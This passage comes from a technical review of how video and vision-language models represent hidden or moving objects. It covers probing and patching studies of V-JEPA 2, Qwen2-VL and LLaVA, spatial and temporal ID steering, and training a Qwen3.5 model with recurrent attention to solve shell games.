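In other experiments, the Large model's encoder and predictor were trained together for a further 16,000 steps. Three runs used only tube masks, two on the same videos of people and robots and one on short internet-style clips. A fourth run mixed tube masks with masks that cover only part of a clip's duration, and added some rendered scenes with boxes. The table shows each model's scores and how often each world was the nearest for a moving ball after 0.8 seconds.

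| Large model | Moving ball kept at 0.8 s | Moving ball kept at 1.33 s | Stationary ball kept at 1.07 s | Moving / static / gone at 0.8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 / 0.03 / 0.97 |
| Tube masks, first run | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.45 / 0.37 / 0.18 |
| Tube masks, second run | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.27 / 0.57 / 0.17 |
| Tube masks, internet-style clips | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.72 / 0.17 / 0.12 |
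| Mixed masks | 0.32 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.10 / 0.82 / 0.08 |

With tube masks, carry-over lasted 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, and the moving world was the most frequent answer in two of the three runs. This is the clearest sign in these experiments of a hidden object continuing along its path, but it is strong only for the internet-style clips. In the first run, the moving world's lead of 45% to 37% is within chance variation for 60 scenes, and in the second run, which differs only in its random seed, the static world was more frequent.

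Even the run with the internet-style clips doesn't fit the idea of an updated position very well. The model kept a stationary ball in only 15% of scenes after 1.07 seconds, but it kept a moving one for 1.6 seconds. A model that stored the ball's position and moved it at the ball's speed should do best with a stationary ball, because the position never changes. It seems more likely that this model learned to extend visible motion into the period when the ball is hidden. The predictor can do this without storing anything, since its input at every hidden step includes the frames in which the ball approaches.

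The habit a model learns depends on its training videos as well as its mask. Xie and Alanwar also trained the Huge predictor on rendered scenes, using one kind of mask at a time. Tube masks, temporally partial masks and masks that hide the whole future gave a carry-over of 1.3 to 1.6 seconds, and all three models kept a stationary ball in at least 77% of scenes at every step. In these scenes an object that goes behind a mask keeps moving, so continuing its path is the right prediction under any mask. Training on natural videos with temporally partial masks had instead produced a frozen ball.

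Another set of rendered scenes shows that a model needs little training on objects that persist to pass the two-world test. In one version the objects moved normally, in another they never moved, and in a third they jumped to random places in every frame. After 0.53 seconds, the model trained on normal motion kept a moving ball in 98% of scenes, the one trained on still objects in 72%, and the one trained on jumping objects in 95%. After 1.07 seconds, the figures were 88%, 18% and 58%. The jumping scenes could not have taught a model that objects persist, because no object could be followed from one frame to the next. The model trained on them may have become used to the renderer's style, or it may have copied the last view. Copying the last view also scored 58% at 1.07 seconds.

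The continued training differed from V-JEPA 2's original training in several ways, including clip length, masking ratio and the number of clips. Xie and Alanwar did not vary these one at a time, so we don't know why more training with the same kind of mask gave the model a carry-over that the released version lacks.

### Balls in boxes

Xie and Alanwar ran a similar box test on Cosmos-Predict1-4B, an Nvidia model that turns video into discrete tokens and predicts the next ones. A ball went into a box that either stayed still or moved, and the box opened after 1.07 or 2.13 seconds.

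The score is how much more likely the tokens showing the ball were under Cosmos than the tokens showing an empty box, minus the same quantity for a control. It is measured in nats, and each nat is a factor of about 2.7 in likelihood.

| Box | Hidden for | Compared with a box that never held a ball | Compared with a ball that left the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 1.07 s | +35.8 | +20.7 |
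| Stationary | 2.13 s | +38.7 | +18.7 |
| Moving | 1.07 s | +20.1 | −2.7 |
| Moving | 2.13 s | +18.2 | −10.3 |

If Xie and Alanwar had used only the box that never held a ball as a control, Cosmos would seem to remember the ball whether or not the box moved. The exit control shows that, when the box moves, having seen a ball anywhere is enough to explain the result. Cosmos would produce this pattern if it stored a fixed position for the ball, because that position is correct only when the box stays still. But the test measured only the opened box, so it doesn't show that Cosmos placed the ball at its old position. The negative values remain unexplained.

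VideoMAE, which restores missing pixels, kept almost nothing even without a box. Its Large version restored the biggest ball for 0.3 seconds, and its Base versions restored no ball.

V-JEPA 2 learned to predict that a hidden ball would still be in its box after Xie and Alanwar trained only its predictor, for 3,000 steps, on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The fraction of scenes in which the Huge model kept the ball rose from at most 0.17 to 1.00, for moving and stationary boxes and for every hiding time up to 2.93 seconds. The controls stayed between 0.00 and 0.02, so the model hadn't simply learned to put a ball in every box. Part of this success is expected because the training and test scenes came from the same renderer. Over natural video backgrounds, the fraction was between 0.85 and 0.97.

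Because the box is always in view, this model doesn't need to store a position. It can follow the visible box, or look back at the box's history, and predict a ball wherever the box opens. The result shows that the predictor can learn to link an object to its container, but not how it represents that link. The trained model also kept predicting a ball when the hidden band became visible again at the end of a clip and was empty. It did so in 65–100% of scenes up to 1.6 seconds into the gap, while the predictor trained with temporally partial masks on natural video had dropped to 5% by 0.8 seconds in the same test.

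High accuracy on IntPhys, such as the 98% reported by Garrido and colleagues, is weak evidence that a model keeps hidden objects in its predictions. The container training raised Huge's accuracy from 84.2% to 93.3%, but similar rendered scenes without container masks raised it to 94.3%, even though a model trained on those scenes lost the ball as soon as a box closed over it. Training on scenes in which nothing moved gave 93.8%, and training on scenes in which objects jumped about gave 88.7%. The still scenes lost their advantage over the jumping ones when the errors were combined in another way.

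The encoder also fails with real hands. Xie and Alanwar added images of coins to open palms in real video. A probe could detect the coin with 75–89% accuracy while the palm was open, but only 56–59% once it closed. When they trained only the predictor, it learned the shortcut of predicting a coin in any hand that had once held one, even if the coin was removed before the hand closed. After they also trained the encoder, using clips of coins that stayed, coins that were removed and hands that never held one, the model separated the three cases on all eight held-out clips from one dataset. That is a tiny sample, and only three of the eight clips had a version with the coin removed. The same training cut accuracy on IntPhys to around 30%, well below chance.

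### How encoders represent the motion of visible objects

To predict a hidden ball's motion, a model needs the ball's speed and direction from when it was visible. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, looked for these in the encoders of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. They rendered 392 clips of a visible ball rolling in one of eight directions at one of seven speeds, and trained linear probes at every layer. The probes could read speed from the early layers, but direction only from about a third of the way through the network. So V-JEPA 2's encoder represents the speed and direction that the predictor would need once the ball is hidden.

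The encoder computes motion by comparing nearby patches. When Joseph and colleagues blocked attention to tokens close in space and time, in the layers where direction becomes readable, the R² (1 is a perfect fit) of a probe for direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14. Accuracy at classifying still images fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%. This is consistent with the feature-trajectory account, in which the encoder links features from one moment to the next, but the evidence covers only objects in plain view.

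Multiple units encode direction. Each responds most strongly to particular directions, and together they cover the full circle. To count the dimensions involved, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, removed the part of the activations it used, and trained another on what was left. They could repeat this 40 to 50 times before the probes failed.

Steering showed the same thing. The experiment altered activations so that the probes would read a chosen direction, then checked the result with a separate probe trained on other clips. The average error from the chosen direction was 82.9 degrees without steering, still over 50 degrees with one to five probes, and 11.9 degrees with 20. Because the check also used a probe, this shows that steering changed the direction probes can read, but not that the model would predict a different path.

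From about the eighth layer of the Large encoder, a probe can also read the ball's direction from single patches all over the frame, and a probe trained on one half of the frame works on the other. Finding the direction in a patch is therefore not evidence that the patch belongs to the object or to an object file for it.

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* also finds that the code is widely distributed, taking up 57% of the encoder's dimensions. Removing that part of the activations at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of removing random directions. The paper finds the code earlier, with 96% probe accuracy at layer 4, perhaps because its probes only had to choose among eight directions.

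Joseph and colleagues did not probe for position, and their ball was never hidden, but their results matter for anyone looking for a position variable that can be changed by itself. If V-JEPA 2 codes a hidden ball's position the way it codes direction of motion, adding one averaged vector to the activations could fail to change the coded position even though the code exists. And if the code for direction of motion takes up over half the dimensions, a position code is likely to share some of them, so removing one code might damage the other.

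They also compared the directions that probes used for motion with those used to tell possible clips from impossible ones. The two sets overlapped no more than random directions would. They take this as evidence against a compact set of physical variables that the model reuses for every task, like the variables in a game engine. A model could still have a position code that needs many dimensions or serves only one task.

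### Other models and less artificial scenes

All the belief-probe curves come from one renderer, with a ball moving at one speed along one row. Xie and Alanwar did not test the released models on real video of objects passing behind things. They also did not test a model with built-in memory, which would have shown how high a good tracker can score. Because each scene has only one ball, a stored position, a feature trajectory and an index for that ball would often lead to the same predictions.

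They also left out V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares four video encoders as a grey square moves across the picture, and finds that V-JEPA 2.1 keeps the highest probe accuracy. This result shows that the model can handle missing parts of a video, but not whether it represents what is behind the square.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) probed a wider range of models for whether a clip is physically possible. It used IntPhys 2, a harder successor to IntPhys that includes violations of object permanence. To get a scene right, a probe must rank both possible clips above both impossible ones, which random ranking would do one time in six. VideoMAE scored 31.4% with a linear probe and 73.9% with a probe that could attend to all its tokens, the best result of any model. Yet VideoMAE's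 reconstructions contain almost nothing of a hidden ball. The probes can succeed even if the model keeps nothing of a hidden object, because they read features of the whole clip, including the moment when something impossible happens.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, found a similar gap in models that generate video from noise. They ran the generation process backwards from real clips to recover the models' internal states. Probes on one model, WAN, distinguished possible clips from impossible ones with 81.27% accuracy, compared with 71.36% for V-JEPA 2 Large, even though these generators often produce videos that break the same physical laws. Neither study looked for the position of a hidden object.

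WRBench is the largest test of what video generators do with objects out of view. In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 23 generators produce 9,600 clips in which something happens while the camera, in some clips, turns away and comes back. If a cat jumps onto a bed while the camera points elsewhere, the cat should be on the bed when the camera returns. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models tend to bring an object back in the state in which it left the picture. A frozen state would produce this behaviour, but their scores measure only how well the returning object matches the correct outcome. Some objects also vanished or came back as duplicates, and this lowers the score in the same way.

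The generators did better when the object had moved than when it had changed in place, for example by folding or tipping over. Gen3C, which builds a 3D record of the scene, scored 0.711 on moves and 0.559 on changes in place. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) reports a related weakness, a strong bias towards static scenes in the memories and 3D records added to such models. The text prompt had already described what would happen, so the advantage for moved objects doesn't mean that the generators updated a hidden position. Only 2,073 of the 9,600 clips showed an object leaving and returning clearly enough to be scored.

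## Changing location codes inside vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions, so researchers can change a model's internal code for an object's location and check whether its answer changes. Several groups have done this, mostly with still images and with nearly all objects in plain view. Their results show how models store and use the locations of visible objects, so anything they suggest about hidden objects is an inference.

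### Places as labels

Assouel and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba, six coloured shapes and a caption describing five of them, and the model had to describe the sixth. They recorded the activations at the caption's last word, where the model begins its description, and plotted them along the two directions of greatest variation. The activations clustered by the undescribed object's position in layers 19 and 20, and by its colour and shape in layers 23 to 27.

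This order suggests that the model works out a location and then looks up what is there. To test this, Assouel and colleagues patched single attention heads, using pairs of images for which heads that carry location and heads that carry colour would lead to different answers. Suppose an image shows a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, and the prompt is "This is an image with a red square and a". The model should continue with "blue". In the donor image the objects have swapped places, so the object still to be described is on the left. If a head's output carries location, copying it from the donor makes the model look up the object on the left of the original image and answer "red". If the output carries colour, the answer stays "blue", because the missing object is blue in both images.

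The donor image used to find the heads that carry colour keeps the red square in place but replaces the blue circle with a green triangle. The missing object is now on the right in both images, so copying its position has no effect, but copying its colour changes the answer to "green". The heads that carried position were mostly in layers 18 to 21, and those that carried features were mostly in layers 21 to 27.

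In an earlier step, some heads in layers 15 to 17 match the caption's words, such as "red square", to the image patches that fit them and retrieve those patches' position IDs. The model therefore uses appearance to find the objects already mentioned, works out which position is left over, and fetches the features from that position.

They also changed the position IDs directly. In this experiment, the image had four objects in a two-by-two grid, and the model had to complete the sentence "In this image, the color of the [shape] is". For two places A and B, Assouel and colleagues took the keys of the patches there and averaged the difference over many images:

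D = mean(key at B − key at A)

In a new image, they added D to the keys of the patches at A and subtracted it from those at B, so that a search for place A ended at B. When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model named the other object's colour in 93–99% of cases, depending on the pair of places. The change had much less effect when made in the layers before 21 or in all layers at once. Because D is an average over images with different objects, it contains very little about any one object's colour or shape, so the result is good evidence that this model, the only one tested, searches by place.

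### A label made of a position

Assouel and colleagues note that position IDs resemble Pylyshyn's visual indexes. Neither holds colour or shape, but a position ID is an index made from a stored position, while Pylyshyn's indexes hold no information about place.

The model also treats position IDs as ordered rather than as arbitrary labels. When asked to list the four objects in a two-by-two grid, it listed them in reading order, from upper left to lower right, for every image. When Assouel and colleagues gave another object the first position's ID, the model always listed that object first. The order was less regular when the objects were scattered.

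A label based on an object's position stays with the object only while the object stays in one place. To follow a moving object, the label would have to change at every move, which would make it the same as an updated stored position. Such a label therefore gives a model no way to track objects beyond storing their positions.

Position IDs also get weaker when objects share features, which matters for identical cups. With nine objects in the image, accuracy was 99% when every object had its own colour and shape, and 89% when objects shared them. With 16 objects, accuracy was 79% and 59%. Assouel and colleagues then took the images with shared features and replaced the layer 18 activation at the last word with an average, for the same place, from the images without shared features. This raised accuracy to 94% and 70%, recovering about half of the loss. No two objects in one image were exact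 copies, so we don't know how much weaker the position IDs would be for three identical cups.

### Retrieval by order and by content

Training on images also changes how a model retrieves items from text. *Seeing to Generalize* compares three generations of Qwen language models with their vision-language versions, using lists of paired items and the patching method that Gur-Arieh and colleagues developed. A model can find an item by its position in the list (positional binding) or by matching the content of the question (symbolic binding). The table gives the ratio of symbolic to positional binding in the layer where patching had the largest effect.

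| Generation | Language model | Vision-language version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 | 1.383 | 1.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.218 | 1.282 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.819 | 2.463 |

The vision-language versions relied more on content in all three generations, though the difference was small in the first two. The test contained no images, and "positional" here means order in a list, not location in a picture.

To find out why, the researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on lists of up to eight coloured shapes. When it had seen only text, it retrieved items by their rank and got 37.2% right on longer lists. After they trained it on pictures of the same shapes, and then on a mixture of pictures and text, it retrieved items by content and got 69.5% right on the longer lists. The proposed explanation is that a shape could be anywhere in a picture, so its position didn't help the model find the answer.

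This is compatible with the finding that Qwen2-VL uses places as labels, because a model can do both. Qwen2-VL finds the objects in its caption by appearance before it uses their places. In tracking, however, retrieval by content is re-identification, which fails when objects look identical, like the cups in a shell game. If training on images makes a model rely more on content, that could help it with long lists without helping it in a shell game.

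### Spatial IDs

Position IDs help a model find an object's features. Kang and colleagues looked for the code that a model uses when the question is about the place itself. They asked VLMs questions such as "Is the thermometer to the left or right of the desktop?" about photographs, and about mirror images of the same photographs, for which the right answer is the opposite. They then copied part of the activations at one layer from the mirrored run into the original run and measured how far the answer moved:

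shift = (P_original − P_swapped) / (P_original − P_mirrored)

Each P is the probability of the correct answer for the original photograph. A shift of 0 means the copy had no effect, and a shift of 1 means the model answered as if it had seen the mirror image.

Copying all the image patches had a strong effect in the early layers and almost none later. Copying all the text tokens had an effect only from the middle layers onwards. Copying just the words for the two objects had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers. The model seems to move each object's location from the image onto the object's word in those layers and then answer from the words. As a control, Kang and colleagues recoloured the photographs instead of mirroring them, and the measured shifts were noise.

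To isolate the code, they averaged out the objects, as described in the first section. If φ(o, i, j) is the activation at the word for object o when the object is in cell (i, j) of the grid, the spatial ID is

Δ(i, j) = mean over objects of [φ(o, i, j) − mean over all cells of φ(o)]

Kang and colleagues projected the sixteen vectors onto a horizontal and a vertical direction, and the projections formed a rough grid. The activation for the word "left" was nearer the leftmost cells. In some models the two directions were strongly correlated, so those models may partly confuse them.

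Steering tests whether the models use this code. Kang and colleagues added the spatial ID of one cell to the object's word and subtracted that of the cell mirrored from left to right:

h ← h + Δ(i, j) − Δ(mirrored cell)

Across eleven models with up to 14 billion parameters, adding spatial IDs reversed which of the two answers was more likely in a median of about 64% of cases. Random vectors of the same length did so in 29.5% of cases. That rate is high because the added vectors were five times as long as the activations they changed. Kang and colleagues measured both rates in the three layers where spatial IDs worked best, which favours the spatial IDs somewhat, but the gap is still wide. The effect also depended on which word they steered. In a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, spatial IDs taken from object words and added to object words reversed 81% of answers, while those taken from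 the words "left" and "right" and added to those words reversed 19%.

The models use the same codes for questions that don't mention place. In one experiment, two images showed the same objects in the same places but with their colours swapped, and the question was about an object's colour. Copying the activations at the colour words in the middle layers changed the answer, but copying the activation at the object's word did not. Kang and colleagues suggest that a colour word stores the place where that colour appears, and that the model matches this place with the object's. The place would then link two features, much like a position ID.

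In LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, steering an object's location code up or down also changed whether the model placed the object in front of or behind something else. This weakness matters for occlusion because a ball behind a screen can share the screen's height and left-to-right position and differ only in depth. A model without a separate code for depth would have trouble representing that difference.

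A spatial ID is a stored position because the model uses it to answer. When LLaVA-1.5 and a Llama model gave wrong answers, the spatial IDs on the object words also tended to be wrong, so the later layers were correctly using wrong information. The experiments don't test change over time. In a still image, the model has no positions to update, and it can add the spatial ID to the word after the question arrives.

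### Temporal IDs

Kang and colleagues repeated these experiments for time in three video models, LLaVA-Video, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2.5. They first adapted the mirror swap for LLaVA-Video by reversing the frame order of clips from MVBench, a benchmark of short videos, instead of mirroring the picture. The results were noisier than for photographs, but copying the object words again had its largest effect in the middle layers.

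To extract temporal IDs, Kang and colleagues made eight-frame clips in which two objects appeared at different times, using five pairs of objects in 61 arrangements. Averaging out the objects as before left one vector for each moment, and these vectors lay roughly in frame order. In all three models, the last frame's vector was much farther from the others than they were from one another. They suspect that this comes from training data in which the last frame often suffices to answer a question about time. On real clips, steering LLaVA-Video with a later ID made "after" more likely, and an earlier ID made "before" more likely. Kang and colleagues plot these effects as curves but don't report how often answers reversed, though they did for spatial IDs.

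In a smaller test with LLaVA-Video, the object appeared in one of eight frames and one of three places, and the model encoded time and place along clearly separate directions. A model with both codes could represent "on the left, in frame two", which would be a fixed position with a timestamp. Of the experiments on place codes described here, this one comes closest to the case of a hidden object, because the object is out of view by the end of the clip. But the object did not move while out of view, and the model still had the tokens of frame two when the question came. It could have read the place and time from them then, without storing anything while the object was absent.

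### Location from the object's own patches

If a model has to see an object to locate it, hiding the object removes the information the model needs. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) studied how LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 draw a box around an object in a photograph. Replacing the tokens that covered the object with an average token lowered the score for the boxes from 35.3% to 5.9% in the smaller LLaVA model and from 72.6% to 11.3% in InternVL. Replacing a similar number of random tokens made almost no difference.

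Copying some of the object's tokens into the ring of patches around it made the models draw a larger box to match. The copied parts could be out of place, with an animal's eye below its mouth, for example. Shuffling the tokens within the object's outline halved InternVL's score but left LLaVA's boxes almost unchanged, so the arrangement of the object's features hardly affects where LLaVA draws the box. The size and position of the box therefore depend on which patches hold those features, and a ball under a cup has no such patches.

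Schaumlöffel and colleagues also trained probes to read each token's position in the grid. The probes worked in the vision encoder's early layers but failed towards its end. They improved again in the language model, peaking at layer 12 in the smaller LLaVA model and layer 7 in InternVL. The language model seems to rebuild the image's layout from the order of the tokens and from strong signals at the four corners. A search for a hidden object's position should therefore include the language model's layers, because little of the layout may be readable when the image enters them.

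Such a search could include a control based on how Schaumlöffel and colleagues chose their photographs. Models sometimes report an object because its surroundings make it likely, so the team erased each object with an image-editing program and kept only the photographs where the models then stopped reporting it. A model may likewise report a ball under one of the cups because shell games normally have a ball. Testing it on clips with cups and no ball would show whether it does this.

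### Blocking the links between frames

Following an object through a video requires some connection between frames, and two studies of video models disagree about how much these connections matter. In *Map the Flow*, Kim and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model built for images, on questions about videos. They then blocked video tokens from attending to earlier frames in layers 1 to 16, the first half of the network. The table shows how many of the model's correct answers became wrong. The last column shows the loss we would expect from guessing.

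| Question | Options | Answers lost | Loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two opposite actions takes place | 2 | 24.1% | 50% |
| Which action came first | 2 | 20.2% | 50% |
| Which scene came first | 2 | 18.0% | 50% |
| Which way an object moves | 4 | 44.8% | 75% |
| How many objects are moving | 4 | 60.8% | 75% |

Accuracy fell most on questions about moving objects, even after allowing for the number of options. In one example, with the links blocked, the model answered that a purple sphere moving right was moving left. When Kim and colleagues blocked the same links in LLaVA-NeXT-7B without the video training, it was mostly unaffected, so the video-trained model had learned from the video questions to compare frames.

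The question comes after the video, so this model must have compared the frames before it knew which object the question would be about. For questions about motion, the result of that comparison then passed to the question's words about the object, and from there to the right option. Location information moves onto object words in a similar way in still images. Kim and colleagues cut 58% of the attention links, keeping only the routes they had identified, and the model's score on a benchmark of motion questions barely changed (51.2% against 51.5%). Cutting the same number at random lowered the score to 40.1%.

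*An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* reports a different result from tests of four video models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on three general benchmarks. Blocking attention between frames in every layer reduced accuracy only slightly. Blocking the text tokens' attention to the video reduced it much more, leaving the models with between 48% and 70% of their normal scores. The paper concludes that these models depend mainly on information passing frame by frame from the video to the question's tokens.

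The most likely reason for the disagreement is the choice of questions. Many questions about ordinary videos can be answered from one good frame, whereas Kim and colleagues chose questions from a benchmark meant to require knowing the order of events. MVBench, one of the three general benchmarks, tests object permanence in only 200 of its 4,000 questions. If blocking the links between frames had lowered the score on those 200 by 40 points, the benchmark average would have fallen by only 2 points.

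For a shell game, Kim and colleagues' results are probably the better guide, because no single frame shows where the ball is. They suggest that a model would track the ball while processing the video rather than search for it once it reaches the question. They can't show whether the model would do this by matching features from frame to frame or by comparing stored positions, because both need links between frames.

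### Which tokens matter, and when

Zhang and colleagues ran the *CircuitProbe* token replacements described earlier on several models. In the image-trained version of LLaVA-NeXT, replacing the object's tokens cut accuracy on open-ended questions by 81.9%, while replacing 900 random tokens cut it by 10.6%. The effect was smaller in the video-trained version of LLaVA-OneVision, where the same replacements cut accuracy by 39.2% and 9.6%. The clip selection exaggerates the difference, because Zhang and colleagues kept only clips in which masking the object had already made the model fail.

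They then replaced the object's tokens with the embedding of its name, such as "towel". In one model this raised accuracy from 17.3% to 82.9%. A wrong name made the answers worse. Most of the questions evidently required the model to know which object was at those patches, but little about its exact appearance.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the models used the order of events by rearranging the frames of clips that each model had got right. LLaVA-OneVision still answered 79.3% correctly when the frames were shuffled but only 54.4% when they were reversed. Qwen2.5-VL scored 89.1% and 79.4%, respectively. Shuffling destroys more of the order than reversal does, so a model that follows events step by step should lose at least as much accuracy from shuffling. A model that gives extra weight to the last frames would lose more from reversal, which puts the opening frames at the end. But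 reversal can also change the correct answer, for example by making a person who stands up appear to sit down.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at which words the activations at one patch most resembled while a person in the video stood up. Words related to sitting persisted into frames where the person was already rising. They conclude that these models describe each frame and add up the descriptions, without explicitly representing change. This favours the account in which a model re-reads the video over those in which it follows an object. A model that worked this way would fail in a shell game, because frames with three identical cups have the same description whichever cup hides the ball.

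### Following a line

On the feature-trajectory account, a model must move from one point to the next without slipping onto a neighbour. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this in still images by having models follow a line from a marked start and name the coloured dots along it in order. In one task, the line was a spiral, and people scored about 99% even when its turns were close together. As the turns got closer, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 20.3% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 96.0% to 48.3%. Many errors were jumps to the next turn of the spiral, much like Molmo2's jumps from one identical cup to another when it writes out a trajectory. Letting GPT-5.4 reason first raised its accuracy on the tightest spirals by 55.5 points, but it used nearly seven times as many tokens on them as on the loosest ones. In its reasoning, it often reconstructed the shape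 of the spiral instead of following the line. The paper did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Sol.

Hong and colleagues then trained two probes on Qwen3-VL-8B's activations at the patch that shows one dot. Probe A predicts the colour of that dot, and Probe B predicts the colour of the next dot along the line.

| Other lines nearby | Traced correctly | Probe A | Probe B, best encoder layer |
|---|---|---|---|
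| None | 100% | 100% | 57.0% |
| One | 98% | 100% | 48.4% |
| Two | 28% | 100% | 36.6% |

The model always represented which dot was at the patch, but its information about what came next got weaker as other lines appeared. This weakening was already present in the vision encoder, and a larger encoder did not help. Similarly, the encoder's attention favoured the true next dot over a dot on a neighbouring line less strongly when the neighbouring lines resembled the right one.

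But Probe B can't capture everything the model uses. With no other lines, the probe was right only 57% of the time, while the model traced every line perfectly. Adding one line lowered the probe's accuracy by 8.6 points and the model's by only 2. The link to the next dot may be stored in other tokens or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

These results suggest that the models tested don't reliably follow a chain of visual features, at least along a line in one image. Video makes this easier in that a cup moves only a short distance between frames, but harder in that the model has to find the next link in another frame. When two identical cups cross, each has a neighbour that looks exactly like it, as in the cases where the models lost the line.

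### When the patches are gone

Most of the mechanisms above begin with patches that show the object. In Qwen2-VL, a position ID for a hidden ball's place would fetch the features of the cup. The localisation method that Schaumlöffel and colleagues describe would have no patches to draw a box around. A spatial ID could still exist if the word "ball" attends to the opening frames, where the ball was visible, and copies its place from there. The model would write this position after the question arrived and would not update it, so it would name the ball's starting slot however often the cups had moved. Some of the wrong answers that Liu and Lee printed name that slot, but a model that only described the first frame would give the same answers.

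The averaging method of Kang and colleagues could test the idea. A researcher would render shell games in which every combination of opening slot and final slot is equally common, then record the activations at the word "ball". Averaging these activations by opening slot and, separately, by final slot gives two sets of codes. If only the opening-slot codes steer the model's answer, the model has kept the ball's first position without updating it. If the final-slot codes steer the answer, the model has worked out the ball's new position, either during the video or after the question. The attention knockout described earlier, which limits the question to the last frame, could show which.

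Like the patching test, this test needs a model that can play the game without writing out its reasoning. Ye and colleagues trained such a model and found an internal state that follows the ball while a cup covers it.

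## Inside a model trained to solve the shell game

The tests described so far need an open model that tracks the ball without writing down its position. Training on final answers alone failed for Liu and Lee, but Ye and colleagues trained a Qwen3.5-4B that solved VET-Bench, though not longer games. They then changed the model's attention so that it could play much longer games, and looked for the ball's position inside both versions.

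### Supervision after every frame group

The shell game is hard to learn from final answers alone because following only some of the swaps doesn't improve a model's guess. Suppose there are three cups and every pair is equally likely to swap. A viewer who follows four of five swaps can still only guess where the ball ends up, because the missed swap is equally likely to leave it in any of the three slots and the later swaps don't reduce that uncertainty. A network that has learned to read four swaps therefore scores no higher than an untrained one, so training has no gradual improvement to build on. Liu and Lee compare this with parity, the problem of deciding whether a list contains an odd number of ones, which transformers can compute in principle but struggle to learn from final answers.

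Ye and colleagues gave the model a target at every step. Qwen3.5's vision encoder merges two consecutive frames into one frame group, which covers a quarter of a second at 8 frames per second. In the still-image games from MET-Bench, each picture of a swap is a group of its own. A marker token closes every group, and during training the model has to name the ball's current slot at each marker as well as answer the question at the end. The loss is

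L = −log p(a | G₁…G_T, q) − Σₜ log p(sₜ | G₁…Gₜ)

where G₁ to G_T are the frame groups, q is the question, a is the answer and sₜ is the ball's slot after group t. The target after the first swap depends only on the starting slot and that one swap, so the model gets credit as soon as it learns a single update.

The clearest evidence that these extra targets matter is that without them, the recurrent model described below scored between 32% and 36% on every test after 2,500 training steps. Ye and colleagues don't report a run of the ordinary model without the extra targets. They also used a newer and larger model than Liu and Lee did, and trained it on 20,000 videos, including many with only a few swaps, while Liu and Lee repeated the same 500 videos 60 times. Cohen and Mooney also found that fine-tuning on the final state alone did not generalise, so the two groups' results probably don't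 conflict.

The extra targets weren't enough for long games. The fine-tuned model was near chance on 16-swap cup games, which are twice as long as any in its training. It was near chance even on 30 still images, although its training included that length.

### Attention that reads its own output

Ye and colleagues think that the ordinary model fails because it cannot reuse a result within the same layer. Suppose the ball starts in slot 1, then slots 1 and 2 swap, then slots 2 and 3. In some attention layer, the tokens of the first swap combine the starting slot with the swap, and the layer's output for them represents "slot 2". The tokens of the second swap need that result. But an ordinary layer computes its keys and values from its input:

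kⱼ = W_K x̄ⱼ, vⱼ = W_V x̄ⱼ

Here x̄ⱼ is the normalised input at token j, and W_K and W_V are matrices learned in training. The input for the first swap's tokens doesn't yet contain "slot 2", so the second swap's tokens can't read "slot 2" until the next attention layer. Each further swap can require another layer for the same reason.

RecurrentVLM, the modified model, computes the keys and values of a frame group a second time once the group is finished, now from the layer's output z:

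k̃ⱼ = W_K z̄ⱼ, ṽⱼ = W_V z̄ⱼ, for every token j in the finished group

Tokens in later groups read these new keys and values, while tokens within one group still read each other's ordinary ones. The output for group t therefore depends on the same layer's outputs for all earlier groups:

z(Gₜ) = f(x(Gₜ), z(G₁), …, z(Gₜ₋₁))

In the example, the second swap's tokens can now read "slot 2" in the same layer that produced it, combine it with their own swap and output "slot 3". The number of updates grows with the length of the video rather than with the depth of the network. The change adds no weights because the layer reuses W_K and W_V.

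The idea comes from *The Recurrent Transformer* (Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to text one token at a time. Each token attends to itself, so the layer needs the token's key and value before it has computed the output that determines their final values. Oncescu and colleagues solve this with a temporary pair, computed from the input and used only for that token, and a persistent pair, computed from the output and read by all later tokens. Ye and colleagues estimate that updating after every token would make each training step about 50 times slower on video. Updating after every frame group makes it 2.5 times slower.

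Attention layers make up only 8 of Qwen3.5-4B's 32 layers. The other 24 are Gated DeltaNet (GDN) layers, which already carry a state, a matrix S, from token to token:

Sₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ kₜvₜᵀ

The gate α fades old content, and β sets how strongly a new key and value overwrite it. If S had one row per cup, swapping the first two rows would take the key (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, but in Qwen3.5 β stays between 0 and 1. With β = 1, the same key replaces both rows with their average, which erases the difference between the cup with the ball and the cup without it.

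This limit assumes exact arithmetic. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that rounding lets such layers solve some problems the limit rules out, such as telling odd counts from even ones. The paper also reports training models with 275 million parameters on text that mixes swaps of variables with new assignments. Models built from layers with β up to 1 learned this task at the lengths used in training but failed as soon as the sequences got longer. Those with β up to 2 handled sequences about ten times as long.

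### Longer games

Ye and colleagues compared their change with three others, using the same data and losses:

| Change to Qwen3.5-4B | VET-Bench, 5 swaps | Still images, 10 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Still images, 50 swaps | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.6% | 37% | 38% | 1.0× |
| Running the whole model twice | 100% | 57.4% | 31% | 42% | 1.8× |
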